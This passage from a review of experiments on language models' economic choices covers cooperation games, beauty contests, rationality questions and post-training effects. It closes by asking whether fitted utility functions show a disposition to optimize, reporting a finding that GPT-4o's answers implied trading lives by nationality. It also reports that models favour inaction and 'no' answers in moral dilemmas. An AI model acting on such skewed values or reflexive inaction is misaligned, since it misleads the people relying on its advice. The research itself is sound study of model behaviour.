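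On average, the three models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. Overall, each model cooperated slightly more than half the time, mostly because of the even mix of partners. The models also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation (61.9 per cent) than with those who had a bad one (41.5 per cent). Facial expressions had no significant effect on average.

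As a check, the experiment included the harmony game, in which cooperating earns each player more whatever the other does. The three reasoning models always cooperated, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. These older models sometimes matched a partner's behavior even when this only lost them points, while the newer reasoning models responded to the payoffs as well as to the partner.

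These results are consistent with the ones from 2025. Defecting always benefits a player in a one-shot game, but cooperating can also benefit a player in a long game with a partner who returns cooperation. o1's low cooperation in repeated games is harder to reconcile, though o1 did not know how long it would play, and its partners were other models that adjusted their behavior. De Melo and colleagues also caution that their older and newer models differ in much more than reasoning. On their measure of how strongly the partner's strategy affected choices, Claude and GPT each scored nearly the same in both generations, while Gemini rose from 0.318 to 0.863. People scored 0.183, but they differ more from one another, which lowers this measure.

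Refusing to cooperate with an extortionate partner may reduce a player's own payoff, even though it looks selfish. Over a long game, an extortionate strategy links the two players' scores, so the other player earns the most by cooperating every time, although the extortionist earns even more. Defecting gives up some of that money, much as rejecting a low offer does in the ultimatum game. However, the models didn't know their partner's strategy, and in some explanations they described their choices as tit-for-tat.

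In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, but the Gemini 3 models in Affonso's experiment never cooperated in the last round. Reputation, or some other feature of the setup, reversed a strategy that had looked fixed.

### The beauty contest

Choosing well in these games depends on predicting the other player. The beauty contest tests this more directly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If others work this out too, the best guess is about 22, then 15, and so on. The only number that nobody would want to change, once everyone has reasoned this way, is 0. (With whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium.)

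Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of this game from earlier human experiments, asking each version 50 times. The prompts described the other players. In three versions with a target of two-thirds, the average guesses were:

| Chooser | 18 players, students | Two players, students | Two players, conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|
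| People | 36.7 | 35.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0.9 |

The models guessed lower than people, which Alekseenko and colleagues interpret as greater sophistication. But in the 18-player game, the winning number against students who average 36.7 is about 24. The two GPT-4o models would have come closest to it, and Llama 4 Maverick, whose guess was nearest to equilibrium, would have done worst. Scoring models by wins avoids rewarding them for overestimating their opponents. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this by entering models in contests against the recorded guesses of real people.

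With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's guess, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number and 0 therefore never loses. Even so, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the conference audience, who were economists and psychologists, chose 0 in the original experiment. The models also missed the general solution, which is to choose 0 against any opponent. Llama usually chose 0 against the experts but guessed much higher against students. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the experiment with the models, adds that the researchers found no written answer that correctly explained why 0 is always the best choice.

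The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. When the target was half the average, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.1 against people who score highly on a test of careful thinking and 16.6 against people who score badly. The prompt also described the model as having the same abilities as its opponents, so role-playing may explain some of the difference.

Earlier models hardly reasoned about opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 guessed 50 in a three-player guessing contest. People guessed lower against these models than against other people, so they overestimated the models.

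People still have an advantage in some strategic games. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their troops among several battlefields and win each battlefield where they have more than their opponent. No division is best against every opponent, and a predictable division is easy to beat. People outperformed the language models, many of which submitted simple, stereotyped divisions.

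### Fifteen earlier comparisons with people

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen comparisons of models and people published since 2022. In most of them, models split money more equally than people, cooperated more and guessed closer to equilibrium in beauty contests. But Teo could rarely extract the size of the difference, and the only firm comparison of cooperation rates is 65 per cent for GPT-3.5 against 37 per cent for people. Most of the models in the review are also old. Of the 25 models that Affonso tested, 14 cooperated more than 37 per cent of the time and 11 cooperated less, so language models no longer generally cooperate more than people, and may never have done so.

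The review also found that models did worse than people in the "battle of the sexes," where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. When the game is repeated, a good solution is to take turns. Affonso's coordination scores include this game but have no human scores for comparison, so they don't show whether newer models do as well as people.

Teo proposes that models reproduce textbook solutions to famous games, while people depart from them because their ability to calculate is limited. This explanation fits the low guesses in beauty contests better than it fits the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting in the last round is one of the best-known results in game theory, yet several Claude models kept cooperating even though they almost certainly encountered that result in their training data.

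## Effects of model size and post-training

OpenAI's newer small models cooperated less than its older ones, while Google's cooperated more, so a release date is a poor guide to how a model will choose. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways. It may have more parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Its developer may also have trained it on more text, changed its design, collected more human ratings or trained it to reason. Papers often describe all these differences as "more advanced," although each could affect choices separately.

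These comparisons come closest to isolating each one. A base model is a model that has had pretraining only.

| Difference | Comparison that isolates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Two sizes from one release, with the same data and training | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B |
| A newer version | Base models of similar size from successive releases | Successive Qwen base models |
| Training on example answers or human ratings | One model before and after that stage | Llama 2 70B and its chat version |
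| Training for reasoning | Two versions of one model, only one of them trained to reason | The Olmo-3-7B pair |

The effect of a newer model version is the hardest to isolate, because each release tends to combine new data with a new design. Comparing one model with its reasoning mode on and off is a narrower test, because the training stays the same and only the written reasoning changes.

### Sixteen questions for 12 models

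Bini and colleagues took three models from each of four families:

| Family | Large | Smaller | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

Each model answered 16 classic questions 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. Six questions were about preferences, including loss aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, and impatience that grows as a reward gets closer. The other ten were about beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads) and overconfidence. The table shows on how many questions each large model gave one kind of answer significantly more than half the time:

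| Model | Preferences, rational (of 6) | Preferences, humanlike (of 6) | Beliefs, rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The older and smaller models were less humanlike on the preference questions and less accurate on the belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly humanlike answers to one preference question and Claude 3 Haiku to three, compared with four for Opus. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two belief questions and Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, compared with all ten for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

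Across the four families, the large models were 23 percentage points less likely than the older ones to answer a preference question rationally, but 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Compared with the smaller models, they were 33 points less likely to answer rationally on preferences and 24 points more likely on beliefs. There were only six preference questions, so a single unusual one can shift the preference averages considerably.

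The comparisons also confound size with version. Unofficial estimates put Claude 2 at about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3 Opus at about a trillion, and the gaps between the older and newer GPT and Gemini models are at least as large. Only the older and newer Llama models are the same size, at 70 billion parameters each. GPT-4o counts as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI released it later, has not disclosed its size, and reports that it scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test. The two Llama 3 models provide the cleanest test of size because they have similar designs and training data.

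Some of the rational answers may also have come from a simple rule. In the paired questions about gaining or losing $500, the published prompt lists the sure amount as option B in both, and choosing it both times counts as rational. A model that always picked B, or always picked the sure amount, would be scored as rational without comparing the amounts. Choosing the gamble both times is just as consistent, but Bini and colleagues classify it as neither rational nor humanlike.

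### Forecasts and investments

Six of the models could read charts, so Bini and colleagues gave them two further tasks. In the forecasting task, each new value in a series was the previous value times a number ρ, plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.4 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 20. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.7 will forecast 35, because they expect the high value to last longer than it does.

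People overestimate the persistence of a series, especially when its true persistence (ρ) is low, and so did the three smaller models. The three large models' forecasts for the next value were close to the best possible, but these models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling them the general formula for the series made their next-value forecasts worse, although the same information did not affect people in the original experiment.

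In the investment task, the models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a 1,000-unit endowment to put into each. People invest more when the most eye-catching daily returns on the chart are good. Bini and colleagues report that the large models were more humanlike than the smaller ones in this respect, but only one of the three large models showed the human pattern. The estimated effect of eye-catching returns was negative for all three smaller models. Adding the estimated change from moving to the large model in each family gives a positive effect for Claude 3 Opus, almost none for GPT-4, and a negative one for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though closer to zero than for the smaller Gemini model.

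### Telling a model to be rational

Asking the models to choose rationally helped only a little. A one-sentence instruction to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Telling the models to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no detectable effect on belief questions.

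Bini and colleagues then tried longer instructions on the three prospect theory questions. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement. A summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers by about 29 points compared with the one-sentence prompt. The summary may have steered the models toward typical human answers, much as naming the experiment did in Bose's test of gpt-oss-120B.

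### Size by itself

Other experiments find no simple effect of size. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 2,578 pairs of opinion survey questions. In some pairs, the questions differed in ways known to change people's answers, such as replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden." Larger models did not consistently react more or less to the changes than smaller ones.

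By contrast, *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 13 billion parameters were generally more rational in games than those with 7 billion. The paper measured rationality by closeness to equilibrium, so a model that cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma lowered its score. Many of the models came from different developers, which makes it hard to attribute the result to size.

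Ge and colleagues found that larger models tended to resemble both people and the payoff maximizer more closely. Both resemblances can increase together because a small model that chooses erratically resembles neither. Among reasoning models, extra size made little difference on the simplest questions. When the prompt stated the odds, the 7B and 32B reasoning versions of Olmo 3 had identical fitted parameters.

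### Why reasoning models look more rational

Bini and colleagues tested models released by 2024 and found that answers to preference questions became less rational as the models became more advanced. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost like payoff maximizers. The two findings seem to conflict, but the experiments used models of different ages, trained differently, and asked different kinds of questions.

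Model age does not fully explain the difference. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are newer than all 12 models in Bini and colleagues' study, but their choices correlated only weakly with the payoff maximizer's. Age may contribute, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's later models moved toward risk neutrality even without the separate reasoning mode.

The kind of question matters more. Arithmetic shows which option is better in Ge and colleagues' gambles, but the options are tied in Payne's stories and in the paired questions about gaining or losing $500. The question about unknown odds offers a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on one with an unknown mix. These bets also have equal expected value for someone with no reason to expect more of either color, but people prefer the urn with the known mix, whichever color wins. All four large models gave the humanlike answer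 every time.

Belief questions usually have a correct answer that a model can work out, which fits the improvement that Bini and colleagues saw on them. Preference questions often have no such answer, so a model needs some other basis for choosing. Newer models can still be inconsistent on questions that arithmetic does not settle, as GPT-5 was in its advice on everyday dilemmas.

The evidence is most direct for reasoning training, because the matched Qwen and Olmo versions differed sharply despite being the same size and generation within each pair. Tak and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. With thinking off, the models' choices often barely depended on how much better one option was. Bini and colleagues tested 12 models, none of them reasoning models, and required each choice to come before its explanation, so the models could not write out their working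 before answering.

Reasoning training therefore accounts for much of the difference on gambles where one option is clearly better. The tied questions help explain why larger conversational models could look less rational. Giving Bini and colleagues' 16 questions to matched reasoning and conversational models would show how far this explanation applies to the other preference questions.

### The human feedback conjecture

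Bini and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models give more humanlike answers to preference questions partly because developers increasingly use human ratings in training. They attribute the better answers to belief questions to more data and computing power. Their experiment can't test the explanation about ratings, because all 12 models had been trained using human ratings.

"Preferences" means different things in post-training and behavioral economics. In post-training, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and their choices might reward clarity or politeness. They do not usually reveal which gambles they would take. Their ratings could still teach a model human attitudes to risk indirectly, for example if raters favored cautious financial advice.

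Evidence for the conjecture comes from an early before-and-after comparison. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested whether instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and answers, changed three biases:

- In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular.
- In the certainty effect, people give extra weight to an outcome because it is certain.
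- In belief bias, people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logical.

Their example of the certainty effect has two choices. The first is between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second is between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, someone who maximizes expected utility takes the $4,000 gamble in the first choice when:

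0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives the condition for taking it in the second choice:

0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000)

The same person should therefore choose the same prize both times, whatever their attitude to risk. People often switch to the certain $3,000.

Itzhak and colleagues measured each bias as the change in the share of answers choosing the option that the bias favors. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means the strongest possible humanlike bias, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction:

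| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, cheaper product | Decoy, expensive product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned, plus human ratings) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
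| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after tuning in every family, while the results for the decoy effect were mixed. The certainty effect rose sharply from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which fits the conjecture about human ratings. But the instruction-tuned versions of T5 and Mistral also became more biased, so training on example answers alone seems to be enough to increase bias.

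The base models may also have looked less biased than they were. Itzhak and colleagues inferred the base models' choices from the probabilities of the possible answers, but usually had the tuned models write out their answers. A base model that chose almost at random would have a bias score close to 0, and tuning could then reveal a bias that pretraining had already created. The 2025 paper *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* supports this explanation. In its experiments, models tuned on different sets of instructions mostly kept the biases of their base model, and tuning had a much smaller effect than pretraining.

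Tjuatja and colleagues' survey results suggest the opposite effect for human ratings. Post-training on example answers and human ratings made Llama 2 models less humanlike without making them more stable. The chat versions reacted less than the base models to most of the wording changes that influence people, but more to typos and scrambled letters, which do not change people's answers. Where both versions reacted significantly, the effect was 81 per cent larger on average in the chat models.

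### Inaction in moral choices

Post-training can also exaggerate a human bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. The first experiment compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group.

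In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. For example, a model might answer "no" to both "Should I stay in my job?" and "Should I leave my job?" The pattern persisted in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

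In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and "no" biases. Chatbot training is therefore a likely source of both, though the comparison does not separate the effect of training on human ratings from that of training on example answers. The omission bias was stronger than in people, and the "no" bias was absent in people, so the results do not support the idea that human ratings simply make models humanlike.

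### Base models and human choices

The Olmo 3 models allow a more direct test. The post-training stage that used preferences between answers had no systematic effect on their choices. In Ge and colleagues' questions with payoff histories, fitted decisiveness rose after this stage in all three models. In the small reasoning model, it rose from about 22 to the maximum of 1,000 for gains. These estimates are rough, but they give no sign that learning from preferences made the models choose more like people.

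Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence against the conjecture in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected nearly 26 million answers from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments and measured how much probability each base model and its post-trained versions gave to the answers people had chosen. Post-training made the models match people's answers less closely in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, whether it taught them to follow instructions or to reason.

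On average, post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people, by 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, this effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Comparing only the post-trained models would hide that newer versions and post-training had opposite effects.

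This finding is compatible with Bini and colleagues' results because the two papers measure resemblance to people differently. Suppose 70 per cent of people give a particular irrational answer. Bini and colleagues would count a model that gives this answer 99 per cent of the time as very humanlike. Binz and colleagues penalize each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual answer. The average penalty would be 1.39 for that model and 0.61 for one that gives the answer 70 per cent of the time. Overconfidence does not fully explain Binz and colleagues' result, because the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less often.

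The effects of post-training also vary between developers. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen models more willing to put personal preferences before cultural norms, but had the opposite effect on DeepSeek and Mistral models. What the training rewards probably matters more than whether a model has been post-trained. Centaur, which was trained to predict human choices, matched people better even in experiments it had not seen. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk. Training on human ratings might also make models choose more like people if raters consistently rewarded humanlike choices, but there is little evidence that they do.

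## From experimental choices to a disposition to optimize

An optimizing disposition is a stable tendency to maximize some quantity across situations, including untested ones. A system that has it might sacrifice everything else for that quantity, so it matters whether training produces this disposition in language models. Their choices in economic experiments seem to support opposite answers.

The reassuring argument is that trained models are not extreme maximizers, because an extreme maximizer would not choose as moderately as many of them do. These models split money evenly, turn down some good gambles and cooperate when they could exploit their partner. The alarming argument is that models must be turning into maximizers, because maximizing a utility function produces the kind of consistency they show. Newer models often contradict themselves less, and reasoning models choose between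 gambles almost like payoff maximizers.

Both inferences go from a few choices to a general disposition, and they rely on much the same steps. They disagree only about the last one:

| Step | Reassuring inference | Alarming inference |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function fits the choices | The function is moderate, for example cautious or generous | The fit improves as models become more capable |
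| The fit survives new contexts | The moderation also appears outside the original task | The same function predicts choices in new tasks |
| The fitted preferences drive behavior | Models act moderately as well as giving moderate answers | Models work toward the outcomes they rank highly |
| Models would pursue these preferences without limit | No, they would stay moderate even with extreme options | Yes, they would always go for more |

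If an even split in a dictator game tells us nothing about how a model acts elsewhere, we can't conclude from it that the model is moderate elsewhere. The reassuring inference doesn't need less evidence just because it denies a disposition to optimize.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence that a utility function can describe a language model's preferences. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each of 23 models saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They repeated the questions in both orders to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

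Models do not always give the same answer, so the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. In this approach, called a Thurstonian model, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the means into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

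Larger models fitted this description better. The utilities predicted more of their answers, and the models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, which no ranking allows. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular in less than 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues then added gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If getting $100 has a utility of 3 and getting nothing has a utility of 1, expected utility theory requires the gamble to have a utility of 2. They estimated each gamble's utility from the models' choices and compared it with the required value. The average gap between the two shrank as models became more capable.

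The error also tended to be smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the models had to judge the odds of events themselves (a correlation of −0.68). For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. These trends use MMLU scores as a proxy for scale, so they mix the effect of size with that of better training. They also don't show that the models maximize money, because expected utility theory allows any attitude to risk.

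Another test checked whether models value some situations as means to others. It used 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose one starting point leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, someone who values the starting points only for where they lead should value them at 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds.

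All these results come from choices between A and B. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether the model chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But naming a painting is only answering a question, and a model that always named the most famous painting would give matching answers to both kinds of question without using a utility function.

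A more basic objection is that some utility function can always be found to fit a set of pairwise choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, attribute this argument to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. A function can fit even circular choices (x over y, y over z, and z over x) if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes. Circular choices rule out a utility function only if the outcomes keep the same descriptions.

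Mazeika and colleagues avoided this loophole by keeping the descriptions fixed, and their fitted utilities predicted answers held out from the fitting. This is real evidence of consistency, but consistency can come from rules that have nothing to do with wanting. For example, always spending half the budget on each good satisfies GARP. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes a control test in which five models were asked to rank possible donation recipients alphabetically, and they did so almost perfectly. A utility function that gives higher numbers to names earlier in the alphabet fits those answers very well, but that fit does not show that the models want to benefit organizations whose names begin with A.

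### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the preferences extend beyond the original list. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one feature at a time. Each original outcome and its six variants form a "value ladder". After checks by people and another language model, 100 ladders remained.

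Each model then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times per pair. A model with stable preferences should choose a rung at least as often as the one below it. If it chooses rung 4 over some statement in ten of 20 trials, it should choose rung 5 over the same statement in at least ten. Strict monotonicity is the share of comparisons in which the rate never falls on the way up the ladder. These are the percentages for six models that the researchers tested with reasoning off and on:

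| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning improved the scores of every model except GLM-4.5, but larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, might make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

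When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one about 99 per cent of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which rung was better. Its preferences could therefore form another circle, in which it preferred rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to some other statement, and that statement to rung 5.

Strict monotonicity is a harsh test because a single fall fails the whole ladder for that comparison. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 41.3 per cent would mean a fall at about one step in seven, and 58.6 per cent would mean a fall at about one step in 12. Mazeika and colleagues found far fewer circles, probably in part because most of their outcomes differed more from each other than neighboring rungs do. The models' choices also rose with the ladder overall. In about 95 per cent of ladders, a rung's position helped predict choices that Ajayi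 and colleagues had set aside for testing.

In another respect the test is too easy, because a model that ignored the rungs and always chose the other statement would score 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the table, but on average its choices barely changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Reasoning reduced the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4's choices rose significantly with the ladder, from 77.2 to 66.3 per cent. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent gain in coherence may therefore have come from choices that stopped responding to the rungs.

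### Preferences across different kinds of task

Unlike the gambles, the questionnaires that Fish and colleagues used helped predict models' advice about real dilemmas, even though going from a questionnaire to advice is a bigger change of context. A model that scored one point higher on a seven-point questionnaire recommended the riskier option about five percentage points more often. The asker's risk attitude had no detectable effect, so the models do not seem to have been just telling people what they wanted to hear.

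A trait can therefore carry over from one task to another, but "attitude to risk" is too broad a name for it. Claude Opus 5 rated whitewater rafting at high water 5 out of 7, a fairly adventurous answer, but it advised taking a sure $30,000 over a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, even though the gamble has an expected value of $100,000. Fish and colleagues suggest that the model's questionnaire answers reflect openness to experience, while its choices between gambles reflect caution about money.

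More capable models also gave more consistent answers within each of the eight tests that Fish and colleagues used, although the evidence for one set of gambles was weak. This does not contradict the ladder results, because this comparison covered 52 models from several developers and measured general capability, whereas the ladder experiment compared different sizes within one family. The carry-over to advice was found in a selected group of models, since 25 of the original 54 were not competent or reliable enough for the main analysis.

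Games against other players give mixed results. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which individual and group interests conflict. They described each model's preferences with a utility function that weighted its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a description fitted to play in one game helped predict play in the others.

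One strength of this work is that it allows for choices that don't reflect what the model values. A player may contribute little to a common fund because it cares only about itself, or because it fails to think beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with short-sightedness, a tendency to repeat earlier moves, and random lapses. But they had also used 24 personas to tell the models what to value. Some of the consistency between games may come from following the same instructions, so it is unclear how well a model's default preferences would carry over from one game to another.

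We can also infer what a model values from its medical decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability of each diagnosis and for a decision, then worked out how much weight on each kind of error would make the decisions sensible. Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease is above 20 per cent. At that threshold, 0.20 times the weight on a missed disease equals 0.80 times the weight on unnecessary treatment, so the model acts as if missing the disease were four times as bad as treating unnecessarily. Many models' decisions were somewhat coherent in this way. But the models were often poor at describing the objective their decisions implied, so asking a model about its objective is not a reliable substitute for observing its decisions.

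The moderate choices that support the reassuring inference are no more robust. Models moved away from even splits when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game, and adding a learned pattern to a model's internal activity had a similar effect. An even split may therefore not show that a model is generally averse to taking more.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Fitted utilities can imply shocking trades. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives with the formula a × ln(N) + b, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' formulas gave the same utility. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o had only answered questions about which state of the world it would prefer. It had not made any such trade, and neither outcome depended on its answer.

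In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for the outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives differing by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, which confirms that the models answered consistently.

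The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models that did not see the outcomes judged which piece was better.

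If the preferences acted as incentives, the preferred outcome should have led to better work. Over 8,400 pairs, it won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is not statistically different from half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Versions compared | Average share won by the first version (%) | Range across tasks (%) |
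|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome and dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 47.9 to 53.8 |
| Urging the model to do well and not urging it | 76.8 | 61.8 to 84.0 |
| Calling the model "world-class" and calling it "skilled" | 61.2 | 54.4 to 74.4 |
| Harmful outcome and no outcome | 40.5 | 29.9 to 46.9 |

Exhortation improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the difference. The preferred outcomes brought no improvement over the ordinary prompt, which exhortation easily beat. Allowing the models to reason before writing their essays made no difference, so a lack of time to think does not explain the lack of improvement.

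A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not make the preferred one more likely to win, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. This is evidence against the explanation that the incentives were too weak. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so a small effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of telling the model to try harder.

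The models might also have realized that no sponsor would really fund anything. Zhou and Ackerman can respond that the models' work got worse when the same kind of competition had harmful outcomes. This shows that the models took the stated outcome into account, but not that they believed it. Harmful text may trigger a trained reluctance to help, whether or not the harm is real.

The result for harmful outcomes also complicates the conclusion that preferences are not incentives. If models do worse work when success would fund something terrible, some consequences affect their effort. But a model's own ranking of lives and policies had no detectable effect. Developers have strong reasons to train models not to assist with harm, but no obvious reason to train them to translate better when doing so would help giant pandas.

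A harder objection is that developers train assistants to do good work for everyone. A conscientious human translator might have strong views about charities without letting them affect a translation. Zhou and Ackerman did not run the experiment on people, so it is unclear how much better people would work for a cause they prefer. Their result is strong evidence that these preferences do not control effort on ordinary writing tasks, but a model could still act on them when choosing what to do. They also did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

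### Evidence from advice and refusals

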